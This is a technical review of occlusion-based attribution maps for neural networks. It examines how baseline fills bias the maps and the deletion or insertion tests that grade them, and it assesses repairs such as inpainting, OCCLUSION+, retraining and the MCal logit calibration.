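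The averages also include heavy blanking, up to 15/16 of an image and 9/10 of a question or table row. At those levels, some of the shift may be the sensible guessing described above. But some patches of the brain scans were already black, so zeroing them changed nothing and made the average shift smaller.

Guessing can't easily explain the study's main example. A vision transformer correctly labelled a brain scan "tumor", even when it received only some of the relevant regions. But when the researchers zeroed irrelevant regions and left the tumour in view, the prediction flipped to "healthy". Across many scans, zeroing patches also shifted predictions towards "healthy", even when the researchers avoided the central patches, where tumours were most likely to be.

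An occlusion map of such a scan could therefore mark healthy tissue as evidence for a tumour.

This network was a vision transformer, the type that did well in the 2022 experiments, but here it received zeros instead of a shorter list of tokens. Medical images also vary less than ImageNet photographs. Sridhar and colleagues say it is unknown how the bias depends on the variety of the data and the type of model. They also propose a correction to the model's outputs, covered in the next section.

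### Many patches or one window

Most of these experiments blank many scattered patches, which can make an image look like a crossword. Sliding-window occlusion covers only one region at a time and doesn't create that pattern, so the size of the error does not carry over directly.

Dividing the error by the number of patches would not work either, because the amount of edge is not proportional to that number. A lone 16 by 16 patch has 64 pairs of neighbouring pixels across its border. If 98 of the 196 patches in a photograph turn black at random, there are about 2,900 such pairs, but only about 30 per patch, because many of the black patches touch each other. A network that responded only to the amount of edge would react much less to one window than to 98 patches, but about twice as much per patch. Trained networks also respond to shapes and patterns, which makes the conversion even harder.

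Jain and colleagues varied the patch size from 14 to 56 pixels and found bias at every size, though less for very large patches. Larger patches create less edge for the same covered area, which may explain the smaller bias, but other causes are possible.

These studies also mostly count changed labels, whereas an occlusion map records changes in a logit or probability. A window can therefore distort the map without changing the top label, as the patch over the sky could in the invented dog example.

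The 2022 study includes one test with larger connected regions, using 21,634 images of everyday scenes from MS-COCO. The network has to list all the objects in each image. The researchers covered the people, except where a person overlapped with another object, and checked whether the rest of the list changed. It changed more often for a ResNet-50 with black regions than for a ViT-S with dropped patches. Some changes may have been reasonable, because a person is evidence for a tie or a skateboard. Many scenes also contain several people, so the covered area was not always a single region.

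### Studies with a moving patch

Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, used a true sliding window of 50 by 50 pixels, with a stride of 25, on networks that classify skin lesions. A 224-pixel image therefore has 64 window positions, and each full window covers 5% of it. They judged the maps for an ordinary network uninformative because the image margins, away from the lesion, received noticeable scores.

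Adversarial training uses images with small changes designed to mislead the network. Of five networks trained this way, only the one trained with the strongest changes produced maps that stayed on the lesion.

The high scores in the margins could be a response to the occlusion artefact, but we can't confirm this from the study because Margeloiu and colleagues judged the maps by eye and didn't name the baseline. The networks may also have used image content in the margins, since gradient-based maps in the same study sometimes highlighted hairs and dark areas.

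*Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2019) provides more direct evidence. The agents were networks that learned by trial and error to steer a simulated robot arm towards a target, using a camera image of 64 by 64 pixels. To find out which parts of the image mattered, the researchers blurred a circle with a radius of five pixels, about 2% of the image, and moved it from place to place. They chose blur over the usual grey square because earlier researchers had warned that an agent might mistake the square for part of a grey object.

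Some agents sometimes confused the blurred spot with the target. The score at each position was the distance between the original outputs and the new ones:

score = √[Σ_j (f_j(x) − f_j(x_k))²]

where f_j is the agent's j-th output and x_k is the image with the circle in position k. This distance has no sign. A large value could mean that the blur hid something the agent needed, or that the agent had started to steer towards the blur. On the map, an empty piece of table could look as important as the target.

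Dai and colleagues regarded this as a failure of the attribution method, not necessarily of the agent. They replaced the blur with the matching part of an average image, built from many camera frames, and their example map then had fewer artefacts. They don't report how many agents made the mistake or how often. Still, the case shows that one small patch can mislead a trained network even when it is blurred instead of set to zero.

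### A control region in heart scans

The next study comes closest to measuring the effect of covering a single region. In *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, Han and Kim (2026) examined networks that use ultrasound videos of the heart to estimate its ejection fraction, the share of blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. They wanted to know how much the estimate depended on the ventricle, which experts had outlined.

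They rejected zeros as a replacement. Zeros would put a black region into the ultrasound sector, the fan-shaped part of the picture, and the network might respond to that region regardless of what it covered. Instead, they filled the ventricle with pixels drawn at random from the rest of the sector. This keeps a realistic mix of brightness but destroys the structure. They then did the same to an equal area elsewhere and took the difference:

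u = |change after replacing the ventricle| − |change after replacing the control area|

The control area gives a rough idea of how much the estimate moves when any region of that size is overwritten. Han and Kim tested R(2+1)D, a convolutional network for video, and VideoMAE, a video transformer:

| Network and patients | Effect of ventricle ÷ effect of control | Videos where neither the ventricle nor the highlighted region mattered | Overlap of attribution map with ventricle, compared with chance |
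|---|---|---|---|
| R(2+1)D, adults | 6.0 | 13% | 4.20 times |
| VideoMAE, adults | 2.0 | 62% | 3.55 times |
| R(2+1)D, children | 3.4 | 17% | 4.71 times |

The "highlighted region" is the part of the image that a separate attribution method marked as important. On adults, that method's maps located the ventricle about equally well for both networks, but R(2+1)D depended on the ventricle three times as strongly, relative to the control area. Repeating the test with new random fills gave very similar results, with a reliability between 0.90 and 0.98, where 1 would mean no random error.

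For VideoMAE, overwriting an unrelated area had half the effect of overwriting the ventricle. Without this control, an occlusion score would have attributed the whole change to the ventricle.

The problem was worse when the researchers altered only the two frames in which experts had outlined the ventricle. Replacing the ventricle moved the estimated ejection fraction by an average of 1.73 percentage points, and replacing the control area moved it by 1.82. Because an unrelated area had about the same effect, the first number alone can't show how important the ventricle was in those frames. When the researchers altered all 32 frames, the ventricle again mattered more than the control area, so the small effect in the two-frame test came from the information left in the other 30 frames.

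The control area doesn't fully isolate the response to artefacts. It contains real tissue, so covering it also removes some information. Its cells came from random places in the picture and didn't have to touch, so it may have had more edges than the ventricle. Han and Kim also didn't run the test with zeros, so their numbers describe the response to a carefully matched fill, not to the black region they wanted to avoid.

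## Better replacements and corrected models

Han and Kim tried to keep the model's response to a black region out of the results by using a random fill. A successful repair must reduce the response to the artefact and still remove the evidence the window is meant to hide. Repairs can change what goes into the window, how the analyst scores the output, or the model itself.

### Plain colours, noise and blur

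The simplest repair is to use another fill, which requires no extra model runs. The invented "clear sky" logit shows how much the choice can matter. It falls by 0.01 for each unit of brightness difference between neighbouring pixels. For a 15 by 15 window in an area with an even brightness of 5, the whole score is again artefact response.

| Fill | Score |
|---|---|
| Zeros | 3.0 |
| Dataset's mean brightness, here 4 | 0.6 |
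| Random noise between 0 and 10 | 15.5 on average |
| Blurred copy of the window | 0 |
| The window's own pixels, shuffled | 0 |

Noise does worst because it creates edges inside the patch as well as around it. The patch contains 420 pairs of neighbouring pixels that differ by 3.33 on average, and another 60 pairs across its border differ by 2.5 on average. A stable map also requires several random draws per window.

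Filling the occluded window with a mean colour helps only where the image is close to that colour. Sridhar and colleagues replaced zeros with the dataset's mean colour in their three image tests. The missingness bias fell from 0.170 to 0.097 on chest X-rays, but rose from 0.118 to 0.151 on brain scans and from 0.187 to 0.420 on breast tissue. Brain scans contain large black areas, where a grey patch stands out more than a black one, which may explain part of the rise on those scans.

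The occluded patch can be filled from an average image, computed pixel by pixel over many images, so that the fill varies with position. This suits a fixed camera, like the one pointed at the robot arm. In a collection of assorted photographs, objects appear anywhere in the frame, so the average is not much better than a plain colour.

Blurring and shuffling give a score of 0 in the even sky because they keep its colour. But if the network relies on colour, keeping it leaves the evidence in view and makes the score too low. A blurred lawn is still green, and a zebra's shuffled stripes are still black and white.

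### Averaging over plausible content

Another approach estimates r_k, the average output over plausible refills, directly. The analyst fills window k with N different pieces of content, runs the model on each version and computes

score of window k = f(x) − [f(x_k,1) + … + f(x_k,N)] / N

where x_k,n is the input with the n-th refill. Zintgraf and colleagues used this idea on image classifiers in 2017.

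The formula averages the outputs from different fills instead of averaging the fills first. In the edge detector |a − b| with b = 5, suppose a could plausibly be 4 or 6. Each value gives an output of 1, so the average output is 1. Averaging the values first gives a = 5 and an output of 0, as if the two neighbouring pixels were equal.

With 10 refills per window, a map with 784 windows takes 7,840 runs. If the outputs for one window vary with a standard deviation of 1, the average of 10 has a standard error of about 0.32. Reducing that to 0.1 takes 100 refills per window.

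Filling the window with the same region from other photographs provides real content, but a piece of beach in a kitchen leaves visible seams, and the image is still out of distribution. Content that fits the surroundings avoids the seams, but it may put back what the window was supposed to hide.

### How inpainting restores the evidence

Inpainting uses a generative model to fill in the hidden region from its surroundings. Agarwal and Nguyen, and separately Chang and colleagues, used it to explain image classifiers. Qiu and colleagues object that it is very slow, since the generative model has to complete every occluded image. They also question whether the result explains the classifier, because inpainting replaces the features with generated ones instead of removing them.

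*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) uses a photograph of a husky in snow to show a more basic problem. The classifier recognises the husky by the snow. When a test hides the snowy background, the inpainting model reconstructs it, so the classifier still has the evidence the test was meant to remove.

We can put numbers on this by supposing that the "husky" logit is 0.01 times the number of snow pixels. A 15 by 15 window then gives these scores:

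| Window over | Black fill | Inpainted snow |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 2.25 | 0 |
| Dog | 0 | −2.25 |

The black fill gives the right answer here because this model doesn't respond to the artefacts the fill introduces. With inpainting, the snow appears irrelevant, and the dog appears to be evidence against "husky" because replacing the dog with snow raises the logit.

A better generative model would not solve this, because predicting the hidden content more accurately restores more of the evidence. Picard and colleagues also masked one photograph in two ways, hiding scattered pixels in one version and a more structured set in the other. The generative model rebuilt nearly the same picture from both, so the classifier's output could not be used to tell which set of pixels mattered more.

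Inpainting works better when the surroundings don't predict the hidden evidence, for example when a network recognises a bird that the inpainting model will replace with empty sky. But an analyst usually makes the map to find out whether the network relies on the bird or the sky, so they can't assume the answer when choosing the fill.

### Removing information or staying close to the training data

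Picard and colleagues tested 11 fills on a ResNet50V2, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They used zeros, the mean and median colours of the dataset, the mean colour of the photograph, a random colour, two kinds of noise, and pixels shuffled either locally or across the whole image. The other two treated the image as a sum of waves and shuffled either the waves' strengths (magnitude) or their positions (phase).

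The researchers replaced more and more of each photograph, starting with the pixels that an attribution method ranked highest. They measured the removal of information by the fall in the logits. For the distance from the training data, they compared the network's internal features:

distance(x) = the smallest value of ‖h(x) − h(t)‖ over all training images t

Here h stands for the features, and the double bars stand for the length of the difference between two lists of numbers. A large value of this distance means that the network processes the image differently from any of its training images.

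None of the 11 fills did well on both measures. The fills that lowered the logits most also moved the images furthest from the training data, while those that kept the images closer to it left more information behind. The paper shows this trade-off in a plot, without exact numbers.

Part of the trade-off may arise because the study measures removal by the fall in the logits, which includes the artefact response. For the sky window in the invented dog photograph, the black patch would score the full 3.0 on removal instead of 0.1, and would score worse on the distance measure because it is unusual. Some fills could therefore look effective because they are out of distribution.

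In a separate test, Picard and colleagues gave the network images made entirely of the fill. An empty image should give every class almost the same logit, but for most of the fills they tried, the network confidently predicted a class. So a patch that looks blank can still contain evidence for a class.

They responded by building a fill for each network. It aims to set the penultimate layer, the one that feeds the final layer, to zero. The procedure has four steps:

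1. Average the strengths of the waves over the dataset and keep these strengths, r, fixed.
2. Choose starting positions φ for the waves and add the waves up to form an image.
3. Run the network on the image and compute the sum of the squares of its penultimate features.
4. Adjust φ to lower this sum, and repeat from step 2.

In symbols, the procedure looks for

φ* = the φ that minimises ‖h(F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ)))‖²

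where h is now the penultimate layer and F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image. The fixed strengths keep the image's overall mix of coarse and fine detail close to that of real photographs. If the features reach exactly zero, the logits equal the final layer's biases. The photograph has no influence on them, although unequal biases could still favour some classes.

The images differ greatly between the nine networks shown, and Picard and colleagues conclude that no fill can be empty for every model. Making an image requires access to the network's weights, but each network needs only one, which works for every photograph. The search can stop at a poor solution because the problem is not convex and can have several separate low points.

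Picard and colleagues report that this fill gave a better trade-off than the other 11, lowering the logits more efficiently while keeping the images closer to the training data. When the whole photograph has been replaced, however, both results follow largely from the design, which puts the logits close to the biases and limits the distance to the smallest norm of any feature vector in the training data. The results for partly replaced photographs are more informative because the design does not guarantee them.

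A sliding window is an even harder case because it puts a small piece of the fill into an intact photograph. The optimisation makes the fill neutral as a complete image, but a piece of it can still create edges or unfamiliar patterns where it meets the photograph. The same objection applies to the argument for an all-zero baseline. Picard and colleagues suggest that occlusion could benefit from their findings, but they used the new fill to test attribution maps, not to make them.

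### Weighting each occlusion

Instead of improving the patch, Qiu and colleagues try to correct for inputs that look abnormal. Their method, OCCLUSION+, uses a second network to give each occluded input an inlier score s_k. This network measures how closely the input resembles each class and keeps the highest similarity, v. It then scales the result:

s_k = [v(x_k) − v(grey)] / [v(x) − v(grey)]

The intact photograph scores 1 and a completely grey image scores 0. Scores below 0 are set to 0, and scores above 1 are set to 1. Training the second network on four GPUs took 68 minutes for Pascal VOC, a dataset with 20 classes, and 144 hours for ImageNet.

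The formula for the map has an opening bracket that never closes, so it has two possible readings:

- score = p(x) − s_k·p(x_k)
- score = s_k·[p(x) − p(x_k)]

where p is the probability of the target class. The text supports p(x) − s_k·p(x_k), because it describes multiplying the probability for the occluded input by the inlier score to correct for overconfidence. An invented example shows what each reading does:

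| Window | p(x) | p(x_k) | s_k | Ordinary score | p(x) − s_k·p(x_k) | s_k·[p(x) − p(x_k)] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Ear | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.36 |

Ordinary occlusion ranks the ear first. The reading that matches the text gives the sky a higher score because the input with the sky occluded looks less normal, so the correction reverses a correct ranking. Even a window that leaves the probability at 0.9 would score 0.18 if its inlier score were 0.8.

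Qiu and colleagues apply the same multiplication to RISE, where it makes more sense. RISE gives the visible regions credit in proportion to the probability, so a lower probability means less credit. Occlusion subtracts the probability, so lowering it gives the hidden region more credit. This helps if the patch had raised the target's probability, but makes the error worse if it had lowered it.

Multiplying the whole difference by the inlier score s_k would discount abnormal inputs, but it would also discount windows that hide important evidence. The score measures resemblance to a class, and covering a dog's head makes a photograph look less like any class because the evidence is gone. A low s_k can therefore mean either that the patch is strange or that the window hid something important.

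In the experiments, Qiu and colleagues slid a 50 by 50 window over 224 by 224 photographs. They report a stride of 3 and 2,025 windows, but Captum's rule would give 3,481 windows at that stride, and 2,025 at a stride of 4. They judged the maps with a deletion test, in which lower numbers are better, and by how often the highest-scoring pixel fell inside the box that marks the object:

| Photographs and network | Deletion, ordinary → OCCLUSION+ | Pixel inside the box, ordinary → OCCLUSION+ |
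|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.179 → 0.152 | 93.3% → 95.0% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.125 → 0.134 | 93.5% → 94.7% |
| Pascal VOC, ResNet-50 | 0.183 → 0.251 | 85.5% → 80.7% |
| Pascal VOC, VGG-16 | 0.098 → 0.159 | 88.1% → 84.1% |

OCCLUSION+ did worse in three of the four deletion tests. It did better in all four when the researchers also multiplied the test's probabilities by the inlier score, but that gives an advantage to maps made with the same score. In a user study, 39 people also preferred its maps for all five qualities they judged, including trust and understanding, but people cannot tell by looking at a map whether it matches what the network uses.

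*Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* also changes the scoring, by combining occlusion with image augmentations, the random alterations that developers often use in training, and comparing groups of the network's output vectors instead of single outputs. This could make a score depend less on the exact pixels of one photograph. But every altered copy of an occluded photograph still contains the patch, so any response the copies share stays in the score.

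### Leaving features out of the computation

No replacement values are needed if the network can skip the occluded features. Sridhar and colleagues cite a method for convolutional networks by Balasubramanian and Feizi (2023) that suppresses the occluded region's influence inside the network.

For example, a filter might average three neighbouring values, where two are visible and equal to 5 and the hidden one has been set to 0. The ordinary average is 3.33, which looks like a darker area. If the filter ignores the hidden value and averages the other two, the result is 5. Later layers also have to keep track of the hidden positions, or the gap will reappear as a patch of zeros.

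This is harder for a filter that subtracts one neighbour from another, because it has nothing to subtract when one of them is missing. Copying the nearest visible value would give a difference of 0 and avoid a false edge. But the copied value is still a fill, though it may match the surroundings much better than black. The method also requires changes to the network's layers, so analysts can't use it on models they can only query online.

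Vision transformers can drop the hidden patches, which Jain and colleagues describe as a more natural way to represent missing features. The window has to follow the network's patch grid, so with patches of 16 by 16 pixels it can't move by less than 16 pixels. If a transformer always received all 196 tokens in training, an input with 195 also differs from what it was trained on, although probably much less than an image with a black square does.

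Dropping patches worked less well in the 2026 medical tests, where Sridhar and colleagues made their vision transformer ignore hidden patches. Compared with setting those patches to zero, this reduced the missingness bias slightly on chest X-rays (from 0.170 to 0.150) and breast tissue (from 0.187 to 0.154), but increased it on brain scans (from 0.118 to 0.140). Hiding words from the language model in the same way helped much more on one set of exam questions, MedQA, where the bias fell from 0.161 to 0.027.

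On tabular data, built-in support for missing values sometimes increased the bias. XGBoost accepts empty cells, but using them raised the bias from 0.102 to 0.213 on breast tumour measurements and from 0.106 to 0.285 on fetal heart data. When a split in a decision tree tests an empty cell, the tree follows a default branch. If the training data had no empty cells, XGBoost had no examples from which to learn which branch to use, which may explain the result.

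### Retraining on masked inputs

Developers can also train the model on inputs with missing features, so that occluded inputs are no longer out of distribution. LIME scores for ResNet-50 failed a test before Jain and colleagues trained the model this way and passed it afterward. Sridhar and colleagues used a similar method on their medical models, hiding each feature with a probability of one half.

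The main objection to retraining is that the retrained model may no longer be the one the analyst wanted to explain. Suppose two inputs, a and b, are always positive and equal, and a model returns a. Retraining sets one of the two to 0 at random but keeps the original answer as the target. The model can then learn to return the larger input, which is correct whichever one is missing.

| Model | Output for a = b = 1 | Score of a | Score of b |
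|---|---|---|---|
| Original, returns a | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Retrained, returns max(a, b) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two models agree on every intact input but use different features. The scores for the retrained model are correct for that model but wrong for the original, which relies entirely on feature a. Retraining encourages this change because a model that can switch to a substitute feature does better when features are missing.

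The objection doesn't apply if the developer deploys the retrained model, since the map then explains the model people use. Retraining is therefore more useful to someone building a classifier than to an auditor who has to explain an existing one. An auditor usually can't retrain a closed model anyway.

### Correcting the logits with MCal

Sridhar and colleagues propose a cheaper correction called MCal. It leaves the model as it is and passes its logits through one more step:

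R(z) = Wz + b

where z is the list of m logits, W is a table of m × m weights and b is a list of m constants. Each corrected logit is a weighted sum of all the original logits plus a constant. With four classes, MCal has 20 numbers to learn, and with 1,000 classes it has 1,001,000.

In the paper's illustration, a model gives an occluded brain scan a 70% probability of "healthy" and 30% of "tumour". MCal changes these to 40% and 60%. Adding 1.25 to the "tumour" logit would produce this change.

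To fit W and b, the researchers run the model on intact inputs and on copies with some features blanked. The label for the intact input, c, is the target for its copies. The training loss is the average of

−ln q_c

where q_c is the corrected probability of class c for the blanked copy. A probability of 0.3 for "tumour" gives a loss of 1.20, and a probability of 0.6 gives 0.51. The target is the model's own prediction, even when it is wrong, so MCal needs no correct labels.

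This loss is convex, so it has no separate low points where training could get stuck. If u = Wz + b is the list of corrected logits, the loss for one copy is

−ln q_c = ln[exp(u_1) + … + exp(u_m)] − u_c

The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex, and subtracting u_c keeps it convex. Each value of u is a linear function of W and b, so the loss and its average over many copies are also convex in W and b. The loss for training a whole neural network is not guaranteed to be convex. Each MCal training run in one experiment took five seconds or less.

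Different calibrators can have the same lowest loss, so training won't necessarily reach the same solution each time, although Sridhar and colleagues argue that it will. Adding the same number to all of an input's logits doesn't change the probabilities or the loss, even if that number differs between inputs. But it can change an occlusion score based on logits. Computing the score from probabilities avoids this problem, as does first subtracting the average logit from each logit.

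The size of the bias depends on how much of the input is missing, so the researchers fitted a separate calibrator for each share of blanked features. They report these values of missingness bias, compared with 0.10 to 0.19 for the uncorrected models:

| Data | Retraining | MCal |
|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.00067 | 0.00743 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.0267 | 0.00882 |
| Breast tissue images | 0.0219 | 0.00429 |
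| Exam questions, MedQA | 0.170 | 0.00094 |
| Exam questions, MedMCQA | 0.152 | 0.00901 |
| Clinical records | 0.00559 | 0.00501 |
| Breast tumour measurements | 0.00568 | 0.00002 |
| Fetal heart monitoring | 0.00661 | 0.00335 |

MCal had lower bias than retraining on seven of the eight datasets. The exception was the brain scans, where retraining had about 11 times lower bias. Retraining hardly reduced bias on the exam questions, and on MedQA the bias was slightly higher than without any correction.

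The comparison favours MCal in one respect, because it tests a group of specialised calibrators against a single retrained model. In an appendix, Sridhar and colleagues report that a single calibrator used for all proportions of missing features typically does worse than retraining. Retraining also beat MCal in some cases when training ran longer on the three tabular datasets.

MCal didn't noticeably reduce accuracy on the three datasets for which the paper plots it. It needs logits, which some online models don't provide, and it can overfit when there are many classes. As with retraining, an explanation of the corrected model is not quite an explanation of the original, but this objection is weaker for MCal because it leaves everything up to the logits unchanged.

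### From class frequencies to the ranking of windows

Missingness bias depends only on label frequencies, and correcting these need not correct the order of the windows' scores in an occlusion map.

If the target output is a logit, b adds the same constant to it for every window. This can change the labels of many occluded inputs and restore the class frequencies, but the ranking of the windows stays the same.

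The weights in W can change the ranking, because they combine information from several logits. In the invented dog photograph, the black patch made the sky look more important than the ear. Suppose the patch over the sky also raises the "crossword" logit, and MCal learns to compute the corrected "dog" logit as dog + 0.8 × crossword:

| Input | Dog | Crossword | Corrected dog | Original score | Corrected score |
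|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 8.0 | 0 | 8.0 | | |
| Sky covered | 5.0 | 4.0 | 8.2 | 3.0 | −0.2 |
| Ear covered | 5.5 | 1.0 | 6.3 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

The corrected scores rank the ear first and are close to the true values for information removed, which are 2.0 for the ear and 0.1 for the sky. The correction works because the artefact also changes another class's logit. If both covered inputs had produced the same logits, MCal would have given them the same score, whatever the cause. Matching logits are more likely when there are few classes. On a brain scan, hiding a tumour and placing a black patch on healthy tissue could both lower the "tumour" logit and raise the "healthy" one.

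MCal is also trained to recover the original label even when the blanked features contained the evidence for it, so it may shrink the drop in output caused by losing that evidence along with the artefact response.

Choosing a calibrator is also a problem for a sliding window. Sridhar and colleagues recommend the one fitted to the share of missing features closest to that of the input. For images, they used steps of 1/16, or 6.25%. A 15 by 15 window covers only 0.45% of a 224 by 224 image, so the closest calibrator is the one fitted to intact images. An analyst would need to fit a new calibrator to inputs with a single window covered.

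Sridhar and colleagues tested attributions with LIME and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, but not with a sliding window. On brain scans, they kept only the highest-ranked features and measured how far the model's output for its original class fell. It fell less for the calibrated model, which they take as a sign of better explanations. But MCal trains the calibrator to keep the original prediction when features are missing, so the output could fall less even if the ranking were no better.

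In selected brain scans, LIME also gave less weight to border patches after calibration. This is the expected direction, because relevant tissue is less likely to be there. A stronger test would check whether MCal moves the black-baseline map closer to the right answer for a model whose relevant features are known, such as the colour-counting network.

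## Why deletion tests can miss the failure

Researchers usually run a deletion or insertion test to check whether a repair has improved an occlusion map. Like occlusion, both tests replace part of the input with a baseline and measure the output. The model's response to the baseline can therefore distort both the map and its test score.

### How the tests work

A deletion test has four steps:

1. Rank the features from the highest attribution score to the lowest.
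2. Replace the first feature with a baseline and record the target output.
3. Replace the next feature as well, record the output again, and continue until the baseline fills the whole input.
4. Plot the outputs in order and compute the area under the curve.

If the map ranks the most influential features first, the output falls early in the deletion test, so a smaller area under the output curve is better. The insertion test starts from an input that contains only the baseline and restores the original features in the same order. With a good map, the output should recover quickly, so a larger area is better.

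Suppose an analyst makes a map by setting one feature at a time to zero, then grades it with a deletion test that also inserts zeros. The test first zeroes the top-ranked feature, which repeats a measurement the analyst has already made. That feature ranked first because zeroing it lowered the output most, so no other map can do better at this step, whatever caused the drop.

In the invented dog photograph, a black patch lowered the logit from 8.0 to 5.0 over the sky and to 5.5 over the ear. Plausible refills lowered it to only 7.9 and 6.0. If the effects of the two windows add up, a deletion test on these two windows gives these totals:

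| Fill used in the test | Sky first | Ear first | Better grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 5.0 + 2.5 = 7.5 | 5.5 + 2.5 = 8.0 | sky first |
| Plausible content | 7.9 + 5.9 = 13.8 | 6.0 + 5.9 = 11.9 | ear first |

The occlusion map made with black patches wrongly put the sky first, and a test with black patches confirms the mistake.

### The linear model

Picard and colleagues show that the choice of fill matters even for a linear model. In such a model, setting a feature to zero removes its contribution, w_i·x_i, which is its weight times its value.

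With d features, the contribution of the first feature replaced is missing from all d recorded outputs, the second from d − 1 of them, and so on. The total is therefore

deletion score = d·f(x) − [d·c_1 + (d − 1)·c_2 + … + 1·c_d]

where c_k is the contribution of the k-th feature replaced. The score is lowest when the largest contribution has the largest multiplier, so the best order starts with the highest w_i·x_i. One-feature occlusion with a zero baseline produces exactly this order. So do Integrated Gradients, RISE and the gradient multiplied by the input, and all four methods tie for the best grade.

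The researchers then change the test so that it adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a feature instead of zeroing it. The noise averages 0.5, so it changes the output by 0.5·w_i on average, whatever the feature's value. They conclude that the best methods under this new test are Saliency, which ranks features by the gradient, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. In a linear model, both return the weights.

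A small example shows that this conclusion needs a correction. If f = 3a + b, with a = 1 and b = 5, the output is 8. Occlusion with zeros scores a at 3 and b at 5, so it ranks b first, while Saliency ranks a first.

| What the test does to a feature | Total with a first | Total with b first |
|---|---|---|
| Sets it to zero | 5 + 0 = 5 | 3 + 0 = 3 |
| Subtracts the noise | 6.5 + 6 = 12.5 | 7.5 + 6 = 13.5 |
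| Adds the noise | 9.5 + 10 = 19.5 | 8.5 + 10 = 18.5 |

Adding positive noise raises the output when the weight is positive, so starting with the smallest weight gives the lowest total. This is the reverse of Saliency's order, which gives the lowest total only if the test subtracts the noise. The proof does not account for this reversal, but its main point still holds. The best order depends only on the weights whether the noise is added or subtracted, while under a zero fill it also depends on the feature values.

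In the experiments on photographs, the noise replaces the pixel instead of being added to it. For a linear model, the average drop is then w_i·(x_i − 0.5), which is the occlusion score with a baseline of 0.5. The same holds for any constant baseline. If the analyst uses the same baseline for a one-feature occlusion map and for the test, the map gets the best possible grade on a linear model. Picard and colleagues show that the methods that do best on deletion also do best on insertion, so running both tests doesn't help.

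This guarantee doesn't hold for larger windows. In the six-value example, where the model returned the third value, a window of three gave features 1 to 4 the same score. If the test replaces them from left to right, the outputs are 4, 4, 0, 0, 0 and 0, for a total of 8. Starting with feature 3 would give a total of 0. A deletion test can therefore reveal blur from the window even when it can't reveal a fault in the shared baseline.

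### How the rankings move on trained networks

Picard and colleagues ran the deletion test on a ResNet50 with more than 15 attribution methods, over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and the 11 fills described in the previous section. The ranking of the methods changed so much between fills that a researcher could favour a particular method by choosing which fill to use. Deletion was just as unreliable on a vision transformer, tested with 6,000 attribution maps and nine fills.

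The insertion test ranked methods much more consistently across fills on the ResNet50, over 14,000 maps. But on average, 80% of the insertion score came from images that were out of distribution for the network. The test starts from an image made entirely of the fill, so a method scores well if the first pixels it restores quickly bring the image closer to what the network was trained on. The rankings may agree across fills because they all reflect how quickly this happens, rather than because they identify the most faithful maps. The 80% figure depends on the cutoff for calling an image out of distribution, since distance from the training data increases gradually. The insertion rankings were also less consistent on the vision transformer.

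Most of the deletion score came from the early steps, when a few patches of fill sat in an otherwise intact photograph. Those images were still close to the training data, which is a point in favour of deletion. But they also closely resembled the inputs that produced the occlusion map, so the test was still circular.

### Checking the tests against a known answer

The hand-built colour-counting network makes it possible to grade the tests themselves. Zhang and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by how well they found the pixels that the network counts, then ranked them again with three tests that fill pixels with black. The third test was Sensitivity-n, which works as follows:

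1. Choose n pixels at random, replace them with the baseline and record the predicted probability.
2. Add up the attribution scores of those n pixels.
3. Repeat this 100 times and compute the correlation between the changes in probability and the summed scores.
4. Repeat for other values of n and average the correlations.

A higher average is better. Ancona and colleagues had used this comparison to study how well Occlusion-1 predicts the effect of removing several features.

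The next table gives Spearman's rank correlation between each test and the known answer. The correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one reverses the other.

| Effect of unfamiliar colours | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Off | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

With the effect on, the insertion ranking was almost unrelated to the known answer. Integrated Gradients ranked first on insertion and occlusion second, but they ranked seventh and sixth against the known answer. According to the discussion of the results, both methods used the same black baseline as the test, although a list of settings in the same appendix gives the true background colour instead. A matching baseline did not guarantee a good insertion score, since DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values and also used a zero baseline,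 came last.

The comparison between the two rows is weaker evidence than it looks. As with the occlusion results from this network, it is unclear whether the effect was really off, and the answer key also changes between the rows. The deletion test ranked the eight methods in the same order both times, so the change in its correlation comes entirely from the new key.

The printed correlations also don't match the printed ranks. Applying the usual formula to those ranks gives −0.36, −0.19 and 0.02 with the effect on, and 0.76, 0.67 and 0.43 with it off. The direction is the same, but the sizes are very different. With only eight methods, a correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level, and just one of the six printed values does.

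In the network that counts white pixels on black, zero is the true background, and the correlations with the known answer were 0.94 for insertion, 0.98 for deletion and 1.00 for Sensitivity-n. But Zhang and colleagues had to adapt the tests because this network returns a remainder rather than a count. They changed one pixel at a time and counted a success whenever the output changed, which happens exactly when the pixel is white. The adapted tests therefore count the pixels in the known answer almost directly, so we should expect close agreement.

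### A score that combines two orders

A deletion test can also run backwards, replacing the least important features first. A good map should then keep the output high for as long as possible. The images are the same as in an insertion test, in reverse order. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, combine the two directions into one score:

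combined score = L − M = (R − M) + (L − R)

M is the average probability of the original class when the most important features are removed first, L is the average when the least important are removed first, and R is the average for a random order. R depends strongly on the fill. If a harsh fill destroys the prediction almost immediately, R might be 0.1. R − M can then be at most 0.1, which leaves little room to separate good maps from bad ones, while L − R can be as high as 0.9. With a gentle fill, R might be 0.9, and these limits are reversed. The sum of the two differences is L − M, which can reach 1 in both cases because R cancels.

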